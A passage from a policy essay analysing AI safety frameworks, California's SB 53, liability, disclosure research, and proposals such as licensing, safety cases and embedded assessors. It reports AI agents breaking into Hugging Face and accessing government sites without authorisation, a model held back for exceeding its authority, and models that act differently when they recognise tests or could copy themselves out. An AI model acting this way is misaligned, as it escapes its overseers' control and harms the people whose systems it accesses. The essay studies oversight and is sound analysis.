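These are good reasons to require disclosure, but weaker reasons to require nothing else. A legislature can forbid unreasonable risk without knowing the right numerical threshold. Courts have applied standards of reasonableness to new technologies for more than a century, working out the details case by case. The shortage of evidence also does not favour releasing a model over holding it back, so somebody has to choose a default, and SB 53 allows the company to proceed.

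SB 53 also relies more on trust than on verification. An earlier draft would have required a yearly independent audit, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), but the final law does not. It still has incident reports, whistleblower protections and the threat of action by the attorney general. Each can expose a false statement, but only if something goes wrong or an employee comes forward. Each company also chooses its own tests and publishes only summaries, which makes it hard to compare models.

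Some who favoured a gradual approach now think it has gone on long enough. In 2024, Anthropic wanted outside testing to develop through trial and error before the law required it. The same committee quotes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on governments to "go beyond transparency" and block models that fail high safety standards.

### When a promise becomes a duty

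SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. A developer that breaks its framework now risks a fine as well as embarrassment. This answers one of the oldest complaints about voluntary policies, that nobody could make a company keep them.

But the law also gives companies a reason to make vaguer commitments. Suppose Halden's framework could promise either a trial with at least forty graduates before every major release or "appropriate testing". If Halden promises the trial and then skips it to meet a launch date, it has clearly violated its framework, but it could defend almost any testing as "appropriate". Halden's lawyers will recommend the vaguer wording, and a reader of the framework will learn less about what Halden intends to do.

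SB 53 puts some limit on how vague Halden can be. The company must address all ten topics, and the attorney general could argue that an empty description does not comply. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with just over $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the law treats as large. A fine that small gives a company little reason either to keep a promise or to water one down. Bad publicity from a state lawsuit might matter more in both cases.

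Halden could also change the promise. SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the reasons for it. On a literal reading, Halden could drop the forty-person trial on 1 March, release Larch on 10 March and publish the change and its reasons by the end of the month. The attorney general might argue that Halden was still bound by the version on its website when it released Larch, and the text of the law does not settle who would be right.

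Anthropic has separated its legal promises from its voluntary ones. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53, and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary safety policy. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, for which the voluntary policy has no threshold. But breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may not violate the law. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy and dropped its commitment to pause.

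This arrangement can reasonably be defended because a separate policy lets a company aim higher than the law requires. If the company risked a fine for missing any goal it published, it would publish fewer goals. But the public may not know which promises are enforceable, especially since the voluntary document is better known.

It is also uncertain whether a court would accept the separation. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and the Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits that description whatever Anthropic calls it. OpenAI's two documents are harder to separate because its governance framework relies on the Preparedness Framework's rules about who decides on a release. A regulator could argue that those rules are therefore enforceable too.

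### Whether compliance protects a company in court

Suppose Halden follows its framework, publishes everything the law requires and releases Larch, and somebody then uses the model to kill 150 people. The victims' families could not sue Halden under SB 53, because only the attorney general can recover the law's penalties. They could still sue for negligence, because SB 53 adds to a company's duties under other laws and leaves existing rights and remedies intact. New York's law has almost the same clause.

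To win, the families would have to show that Halden failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the deaths. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety law as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof, since the law may set only a minimum. SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. By complying, Halden would show that it had described its precautions and taken them, but the families could still argue that the precautions were inadequate.

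Halden also could not win simply by showing that its rivals were no more careful. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs with no working radios to receive weather warnings lost their barges in a storm. Few other tug companies supplied radios, but a federal appeals court held the tugs' owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

Halden's documents might help the families. If its framework describes a graduate using a model to grow a pathogen, Halden can hardly claim that such an attack was unforeseeable. If Halden had broken the framework, many courts would let a jury treat that as evidence of negligence. The risk of negligence claims therefore gives lawyers the same reason to prefer vague promises as SB 53 does.

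The families would probably struggle most to prove causation. Halden would blame the attacker, and might add that he could have used a rival's model instead. New York's law expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible. A careless company could therefore escape liability, but because these cases are ordinarily difficult, not because of its disclosures.

Halden could also break the law by misdescribing the danger. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its framework. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest executive who never checked the figures might not be protected. The attorney general would have a strong case if Halden wrote that its classifiers stopped 99% of dangerous requests when its own tests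 showed 90%. The case would be much weaker if Halden wrote that it considered its safeguards sufficient, because reasonable people could share that judgement.

US securities law lets investors sue over materially false statements in a share prospectus. If the prospectus accurately warns them about a danger, they usually cannot claim later that the company hid it. Disclosure protects the company because investors can read the warning and decide not to buy. The 150 people the attacker killed had no such choice and probably never heard of Larch.

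### Attempts to create a safe harbour

Legislators have considered giving developers much more protection, and California's SB 813 shows how far one such proposal shrank. The bill's first provisions on AI would have let private bodies, approved by the attorney general, certify models as safe. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) described the version of March 2025 as providing "civil immunity" for harms caused by a certified model. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records how the protection changed:

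| Stage of the bill | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| Early version | Certification is an affirmative defence, so a developer could defeat a claim by proving that the model held a certificate at the time of the injury |
| Later version | A court presumes that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, but the victim can rebut this with evidence |
| Final law, September 2026 | An audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

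The early version of SB 813 would have given a certificate more weight than the developer's conduct. The final law contains no safe harbour, because a court can consider an audit but must still look at what the company did. An audit may help either Halden or the people suing it, depending on its findings. Developers do not need an audit to release a model. A state agency has until 2028 to set the criteria for the organisations that will specialise in assessing AI risk.

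The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would have gone much further. It would have excused a developer from liability for critical harms if the developer had published a safety protocol, followed it before release and published a report on the model. The developer would have lost this protection only by causing the harm intentionally or recklessly, not through ordinary carelessness.

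SB 3444 comes closest to what critics fear from threshold-and-disclosure schemes. The protocol would have to list thresholds but give only "an illustrative summary" of what the developer might do if a model reached them. Critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. If Halden's carelessness contributed to an attack that seriously injured 99 people and did less damage than that, the victims could sue as they can today, but with one more serious injury, Halden's paperwork could protect it from liability. SB 315, the separate bill that Illinois enacted in July, contains no such protection in its provisions on frameworks and audits.

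A supporter of SB 3444 could say that no company can insure itself against a catastrophe, and that clear rules would encourage careful firms to keep developing useful models. Those arguments may justify a cap on damages, or a public compensation fund like those for nuclear accidents, but they do not explain why a company's own protocol, which no public authority has to approve, should determine whether victims can recover anything.

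### What a permit adds to disclosure

In US water law, disclosure gives a polluter legal protection, but only together with a permit. A factory or sewage works needs a permit under the Clean Water Act to discharge pollutants into a river. If it complies with the permit, a provision known as the permit shield protects it from most enforcement suits under the Act. No permit can list every substance in the water, so courts have had to decide whether the shield covers pollutants the permit does not mention.

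In *Piney Run Preservation Association v. County Commissioners of Carroll County* (2001), a federal appeals court considered whether a permit covers the discharge of a pollutant it does not list. An association of residents had sued over warm water from a Maryland county's sewage plant, whose permit did not list heat. The court ruled for the county because it had disclosed the heat to the state authority, which had reasonably expected the discharge when it issued the permit. In 2014, the same court ruled against a coal company because it had not told the regulator about selenium in its discharges.

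The county's disclosure mattered because a public authority could act on it. The authority could have refused the permit or limited the temperature, and by issuing the permit it took some responsibility for the result. When Halden sends a summary of its internal risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, the office must limit access to staff who need to see it, and SB 53 does not let the office refuse permission or impose conditions. Halden therefore has no state approval comparable to a permit to show a court.

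Even the permit shield blocks only claims under the Clean Water Act. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that people harmed by pollution can still sue for nuisance under the law of the state where it began. A legislature that created permits for AI models would also have to decide how much to protect permit holders. If it made the shield too broad, a regulator's mistake about Larch could leave victims without a negligence claim that they would have today.

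## Whether publishing thresholds has restrained developers

Disclosure rules that set no limit on risk can still make companies safer if having to publish changes what the companies do. Researchers have measured this effect in other fields and found that disclosure sometimes improves conduct and sometimes worsens it. For AI developers, the evidence is a short list of models that companies restricted or held back, and most of the explanations for those decisions come from the companies themselves.

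### When disclosure made advice worse

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment on what happens when advisers disclose a conflict of interest. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title gives the full results. The experiment involved 147 students. Some of them, the estimators, guessed the value of six jars of coins after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. The others were advisers, who could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. They wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

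Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. The rest had a conflict of interest, because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. About half of the estimators with a conflicted adviser saw a note in large type explaining how the adviser was paid. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
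|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers with a hidden conflict of interest gave estimates about $3 above what they privately believed, and those with a disclosed conflict went about $7 above. Estimators who were told of the conflict did not discount the advice enough to offset the exaggeration. They earned 21% less per round than estimators whose advisers had a hidden conflict, while their advisers earned 24% more, though both differences fell just short of statistical significance.

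Individual guesses were further from the truth under disclosure, but the errors in each direction cancelled out, so the average guess was misleadingly close to exactly right. Students also tended to underestimate the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed estimators closer to the right answer by accident.

Cain and his co-authors suggest two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice. They may also feel less guilty about misleading somebody who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later experiments on both mechanisms.

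In a second study in Cain's dissertation, 261 people either estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh or advised the estimators. They had much better information than the students with the jars, and each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds. The houses sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers suggested about $236,000 when their conflict of interest was hidden and $255,000 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly more when they knew about the conflict, but disclosure had again made the advice less accurate.

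An AI developer like Halden is in a different position, because everyone already knows it profits from selling Larch. Moral licensing could still matter, because after Halden publishes its estimate that Larch adds a 1-in-6,700 yearly chance of a deadly attack, its staff might feel they have warned the public and work less hard to reduce the risk. These experiments did not test that, and anonymous students playing for a few dollars had far less to lose than a company does.

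A reputation may not solve the problem. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied advisers with reputations to protect. They warn that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory experiments on disclosure have had mixed results. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Halden's staff may sincerely believe that Larch is safe, which would make any bias in their system card harder for readers to correct for.

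### When disclosure improved conduct

In January 1998, Los Angeles County started giving restaurants a hygiene grade to display in the window. Inspectors had been visiting restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the results in this form. Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) studied 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998 and estimated that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the change, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than it would have with a B.

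Jin and Leslie also estimated that the grades reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. This was their most influential result, but it is now in serious doubt. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that illness was already falling when the grades began, because a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California earlier. It also applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, and found the same apparent effect.

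Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles had still fallen relative to central and northern California, but conceded that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant. The critics answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that adding two earlier years of data removed the evidence of an effect. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, which still suggest that restaurants responded to the grades, but the evidence that fewer people became ill is now much weaker.

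Some cities in the county did not immediately require restaurants to display their grades. Hygiene improved almost as much in those cities, which is encouraging for voluntary disclosure. Customers may have assumed that a restaurant with no grade in its window had a poor one, which gave restaurants with good grades a reason to display them. But Jin and Leslie caution that restaurants may have been preparing for a requirement they expected soon. The grades also came from official inspectors, not from the restaurants themselves. Even official inspectors can be unreliable, and the Transparency Policy Project (2015) describes research that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

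There is stronger evidence from drinking water that disclosure can improve safety. Since 1999, American water suppliers have had to produce a yearly report on contaminants and violations of legal limits. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people must mail the report to customers, while smaller ones can post it in a public place and provide copies on request. *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008) studied 517 Massachusetts water systems from 1990 to 2003 and found that the mailing requirement reduced total violations by 30% to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

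Before the change, a large supplier violated the rules about once every two years, according to Bennear and Olmstead. A reduction of 30% to 44% would lengthen that to about once every three to three and a half years. Suppliers monitor their own water, so part of the decline could in principle reflect less candid reporting. But they were already reporting violations to the state before the change. The change gave customers that information too, so the decline cannot be explained by officials learning something new.

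### Who can act on a system card

Bennear and Olmstead describe how disclosure can change conduct through the market, politics, and decisions inside the organisation. All three are possible for AI, but the market and political effects are weaker than they were for restaurants and water suppliers.

Restaurant grades worked through the market because customers could understand a letter in a window and avoid getting ill by eating somewhere else. Halden's customers can also choose another model, but they have to interpret a technical document that Halden wrote about itself. More importantly, they may have little reason to switch, because leaving Halden would not protect them from a pandemic that Larch helps somebody start.

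Customers have more influence over dangers that affect them directly. If a system card shows that a model often deletes files without permission, a business can refuse to buy it. Market pressure should therefore work better against unreliable behaviour than against the risk that a model helps someone make biological weapons.

Water customers could rarely change supplier, so Bennear and Olmstead think the reports probably worked through politics. Residents could complain to officials, and suppliers may have improved because they expected complaints. But residents could see from the reports whether their supplier had exceeded a legal limit. Where the law sets no limit on catastrophic risk, a system card cannot show whether a developer has exceeded one, so a reader who wants to complain first has to argue about what the limit should be.

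The third route may matter most for AI. Bennear and Olmstead doubt that it explains the improvement in water, because suppliers already had to measure contaminants. But an AI company might not run an expensive test or write down how its safeguards fit together unless it had promised to. Anthropic intended its policy to act as an "internal forcing function" that made safeguards a condition of launching a model. It says that writing a report on its safeguards in May 2025 improved its understanding of the risks. If publication works this way, it could reduce risk even when few outsiders read the documents.

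### Four releases that companies changed

The table covers four well-known cases in which a company added protections to a model, restricted it or held it back. A fifth is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after pausing some of the work on it.

| Model | What the company did | Did a published capability threshold require it? | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Released it with ASL-3 safeguards | Yes, because Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold | Anthropic kept the safeguards and worked to improve them |
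| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Released it with safeguards for High biological capability | Yes, once OpenAI decided to treat it as High | OpenAI released further High models |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Withheld it from the general public | Apparently not | Anthropic released a version to the public several months later |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Held it back | OpenAI did not cite one | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later |

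Claude Opus 4 provides the best evidence that a framework changed what a company did. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with its ASL-3 standard. This is the company's own account, but it is unlikely to have been invented afterwards, because Anthropic published a plan for the safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it activated them. The plan included access controls, real-time classifiers, later monitoring of conversations, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks.

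On 14 May 2025, Anthropic also relaxed the standard's rules on protecting model weights from theft, just before it had to meet them. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. After the change, it excluded all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing the weights. The company called this a minor revision. It may have concluded that the old requirement was unrealistic, but the timing suggests that it adjusted the standard to fit the security it had. The threshold still led to better safeguards against misuse of Opus 4.

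OpenAI's first High designation in biology, for ChatGPT agent, is a similar but less informative case. The framework required extra safeguards, which OpenAI had announced the month before, and the company could launch the product once it had added them.

Anthropic restricted a valuable model, Mythos, over a danger that its best-known safety policy did not require it to act on. KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic withheld the model because it was too good at finding hidden software flaws. The policy, which is voluntary, has no threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic's published summaries of changes to it since February 2026 do not mention removing one. Anthropic's separate compliance framework does cover cyberattacks and may have influenced the decision.

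OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 persisted with difficult tasks better than earlier models did, but OpenAI was not satisfied with how well it respected limits.

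OpenAI's framework may still have played a part. If GPT-6.1 had Critical cyber capability, as GPT-6 did, OpenAI had to argue that the model would not cause severe harm by itself, and a tendency to exceed its authority would weaken that argument. But OpenAI's public explanation did not mention a capability threshold.

OpenAI may have delayed the model because of recent incidents. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and the company had just disclosed that other OpenAI agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when companies faced new pressure over the misuse of their models. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to be careful, because a model that ignores its instructions is a poor product.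 OpenAI may also have been concerned about safety, but these other motives make it hard to credit its framework with the delay.

News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or only delayed it. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that its successor came out on 17 November. According to *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (InfoCity, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is rated Critical for cyber capability and High for biology and chemistry. It is also the first public OpenAI model to reach High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI withheld one model because of its behaviour and soon released another with more serious capability ratings. The two decisions are consistent if GPT-6.2 behaves better or has stronger safeguards, and InfoCity reports that OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters. The episode slowed OpenAI's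 releases by weeks but did not keep that level of capability off the market.

### Missed requirements and late documents

Companies have also departed from their own rules. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and listed four shortfalls. The consequences it described were small, but its responses show how a company can change a voluntary rule after failing to meet it.

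| What Anthropic did | Its explanation | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline | The extra time improved the tests | Extended the interval to six months |
| Replaced the autonomy test named in the policy without updating the policy | The new test was better, and the old wording was ambiguous | Clarified the wording |
| Left out some basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities | The risk of seriously underestimating the model was low | Began tracking such gaps |
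| Did not design tests in one area to show that the model had the required safety margin | Its methods could not predict the margin confidently | Noted the problem in the new policy |

Anthropic said that none of these lapses posed more than a minimal risk. It deserves credit for publishing them, because outsiders learn more from an admitted three-day delay than from a claim of perfect compliance. Some of the changes were also sensible, since rushing tests to meet a deadline can make a model look less capable than it is.

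But the third and fourth shortfalls were more serious than a missed date. The omitted techniques included best-of-N, in which testers let a model try several times and count its best attempt, so the tests may have understated what the model could do. The safety margin was supposed to keep a model from reaching a dangerous level before the next round of tests. In both cases, Anthropic judged the danger low on weaker evidence than its policy required.

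A document published after a model's release can still help researchers find problems, but it cannot inform the decision to release the model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its model card, a short document similar to a system card, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. That may have accurately described its plans, but people could already use the model.

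### What would have happened without the frameworks

Suppose Halden delays Larch's release by six weeks to add classifiers that its framework requires. If its largest customers would have insisted on four weeks of the same work anyway, the framework caused only two weeks of the delay. Nobody can observe what Halden would have done without a framework, and there are too few leading AI companies and major releases to estimate the effect of frameworks reliably with statistics.

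A partial check is to look for restraint where no published threshold required it, much as Ho and colleagues, in the dispute over restaurant grades, looked for the supposed effect of grading in counties where grading had not changed. Mythos appears to be one example. GPT-2 is another. OpenAI initially withheld the full version in 2019 over fears of misuse, four years before companies began publishing these frameworks. Some of the restraint that followed a threshold might therefore have happened without it.

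Thresholds may still have some effect. General caution could explain a decision to wait, but it explains the safeguards on Opus 4 less convincingly, because Anthropic had planned them in detail to meet a written standard. Without its policy, those safeguards would probably have arrived later or worked less well, though nobody can say by how much.

The policy may also have influenced other companies. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies now use similar classifiers against biological weapons. But METR had proposed the idea before Anthropic adopted it, and governments were pressing companies for safety commitments, so the other companies might have acted without Anthropic's example.

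A framework could make releases safer without ever stopping a model, so a list of delayed and restricted models also omits some of its possible successes. If Halden's staff know a year in advance that Larch will need classifiers, they may finish them on time and launch without delay. An outsider would see an ordinary release, even though the framework had made it safer.

The same list cannot reveal the harm that critics fear most, which is that a framework gives executives the confidence to release something they would otherwise have held back. Suppose Halden's board is uneasy about Larch and would have postponed it, but approves the release because the model has passed every step in the framework. This would also look like an ordinary release. The public record can show companies adding safeguards after crossing a threshold, but not how often a framework has led to a release like this one.

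People inside the companies are better placed to judge whether publishing thresholds has restrained developers. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, were beginning work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They could learn more about the effect of OpenAI's framework if the company also recorded its release plans before each major test and let them see what changed afterwards. Without such records, outsiders have to rely on what executives choose to say about their own motives.

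No published capability threshold is publicly known to have stopped a release permanently, so no company has yet shown that it would give up a valuable model because its own threshold required it. Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent went on sale with extra safeguards, and the public eventually got a version of Mythos. GPT-6 Astra went on sale despite its Critical rating. GPT-6.1 Astra may never come out, but OpenAI did not attribute that decision to a capability threshold. OpenAI does say that its newer safety requirements slow its releases. A delay can be valuable if the company uses the time to fix a weakness, and most frameworks aim to make a release safer rather than ban it permanently.

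## Rules that would make a threshold a limit

A developer can still cross its own threshold whenever its executives are satisfied with the safeguards. Four main proposals would change that. A public authority could approve each release, developers could be required to prove that their models are safe, independent reviewers could work inside the companies, or governments could ban some models outright. OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily adopted parts of these proposals, but neither has given an outsider the power to stop a release.

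### Approval by a public authority

An American drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and the company has to supply the evidence. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) listed licensing of frontier AI models as one option for enforcing safety standards. Under such a scheme, the invented developer Halden would submit its model Larch to a public authority, with its test results and a description of its safeguards. The authority could run its own tests and then approve the release, refuse it or attach conditions, such as requiring Halden to sell Larch only to vetted laboratories.

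This would take the decision away from the people who profit from a release. It would also apply before any harm occurred, whereas American authorities now mostly act afterwards. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, four months after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

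The US government has a form of advance review. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that officials are asking developers to submit their most powerful models for a cybersecurity assessment 30 days before release. The White House does not plan to publish the details of its framework, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the assessment is. According to the column, there is little to hide yet because nobody expects to be able to certify a model as truly safe.

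That is also the strongest objection to prior approval, since an authority cannot apply a test that does not exist. Government experts can find problems that a developer has missed. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, then combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents and got a full attack to work about half the time. But CAISI was testing a product already on sale, and showing that one attack works is much easier than showing that none exists. An authority reviewing Larch would have to judge how many attacks it had failed to find. Halden would have the same difficulty, so the lack of a good test is not a reason to leave the decision with Halden.

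Approval at release can also come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that a model could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company while only staff are using it. Governments require researchers who study dangerous pathogens to take precautions long before anyone sells a product, and METR wants the same for developers of very capable AI. Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the EU's AI Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before a model reaches the market. An approval scheme would therefore need checkpoints before training and internal use, which would make it slower and more expensive.

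Congress is unlikely to turn thresholds into legal limits soon. OpenAI has asked for mandatory national rules based on capability (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*), but a company can support such rules without wanting a regulator to approve its releases. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow development, but that President Trump opposes binding regulation. Overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat in the new Congress voted to override, about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them.

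### Making the developer prove its case

If Halden's staff try twenty times to get past Larch's safeguards and fail every time, they can truthfully report that they found no weakness. Under a rule requiring a safety case, they would have to show that Larch was safe enough, and thin evidence would count against release. If they had to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attempt in 200 succeeds, they would need 598 independent attempts, all unsuccessful, by the formula for clean tests.

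*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes that companies write safety cases at several points in a model's development and choose their safeguards partly by how much confidence each case deserves. It also proposes that standards bodies define "precursory capabilities", the simpler abilities that make up a dangerous one, so that every company looks for the same early signs.

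OpenAI went some way towards this on 29 September 2026, when it published guidelines for safety cases for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend tamper-proof records of what agents do, live monitoring that can automatically pause a training run, and "blocking thresholds" for models that recognise when they are being tested. The guidelines do not cover internal use or public release. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

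By November, some research required a safety case. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that checks whether each research job may continue to get output from a model. Any job that involves AI agents must have an approved safety case. If a monitoring system sends a stop command for a job, Control Room cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds, and if Control Room fails, it denies all requests. This makes the rule much harder for a hurried researcher to ignore than a sentence in a policy. But no outside body is known to have a role in approving the safety cases.

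The argument in a safety case also changes as a model gets closer to public release. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolating the model because it cannot yet fully rely on the model's alignment. Once more people have access, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls built into the surrounding system. Staff can test isolation by trying to break out of it. Alignment is harder to test because a model may behave differently when it recognises an evaluation. So when the most people are exposed to the model, OpenAI has to rely most on the claim that is hardest to prove.

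A flawed safety case can also persuade the people who wrote it. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger but did not, largely because the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. AI developers could easily make the same mistake about a model they have used for months. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October after strengthening its security. Three weeks later, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

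### Reviewers inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. OpenAI announced its first four assessors in November.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and OpenAI approves which staff they may speak to |
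| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run. The scope of a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, is not settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings |

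The assessors can see a great deal that outsiders normally cannot. OpenAI says they will receive some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to what each assessment needs. METR can set its own priorities within the run it is studying. The time allowed is also an improvement. When METR staff and a researcher from another organisation investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the investigators said that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

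Still, assessors cannot see everything an employee can. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so a worried engineer might reasonably keep quiet. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

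Apollo's terms for publication are stronger than its terms for access. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an assessor at Halden worked under these terms and an engineer told them that staff had skipped a test, Halden could refuse to confirm it. But the assessor could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, so readers would at least know what to be suspicious of.

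Mowshowitz is glad the assessments are happening and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but he does not think the assessments fulfil Altman's promise. He objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also quotes three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, who say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. The researchers may hold a grudge, but they had worked closely on METR's investigation and know what an outsider could miss.

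Anthropic plans to have a third party check, about once a year, whether the company has kept the main procedural commitments in its policy. The reviewer will not judge whether the results were safe. Like the yearly audit that Illinois requires, this review could show that Anthropic wrote a report on time without showing that the report was right.

External reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports examine the substance more closely. The reviewers receive all or part of a nearly complete report, with only the cuts needed for legal reasons, and assess its reasoning, its conclusions and the redactions in the public version. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. They may publicly criticise the report and the company's conduct as long as they do not disclose confidential information. Anthropic must commission a review if a report is heavily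 redacted and covers a model above the company's AI research threshold, or if the trust asks for one.

The main weakness of the external review is its timing. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report before sending it to the board and the trust. The external reviewers can receive it up to a week later and are asked to comment within 30 days, so their criticism may arrive more than a month after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust see a report, and that it may later require this.

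Neither company has said that any of these reviewers can halt a training run or block a release. Their influence depends on executives, employees, journalists and regulators taking their findings seriously. It can be considerable, but it is weakest when a company has already decided that it can tolerate the criticism.

### Bans that no safeguard can lift

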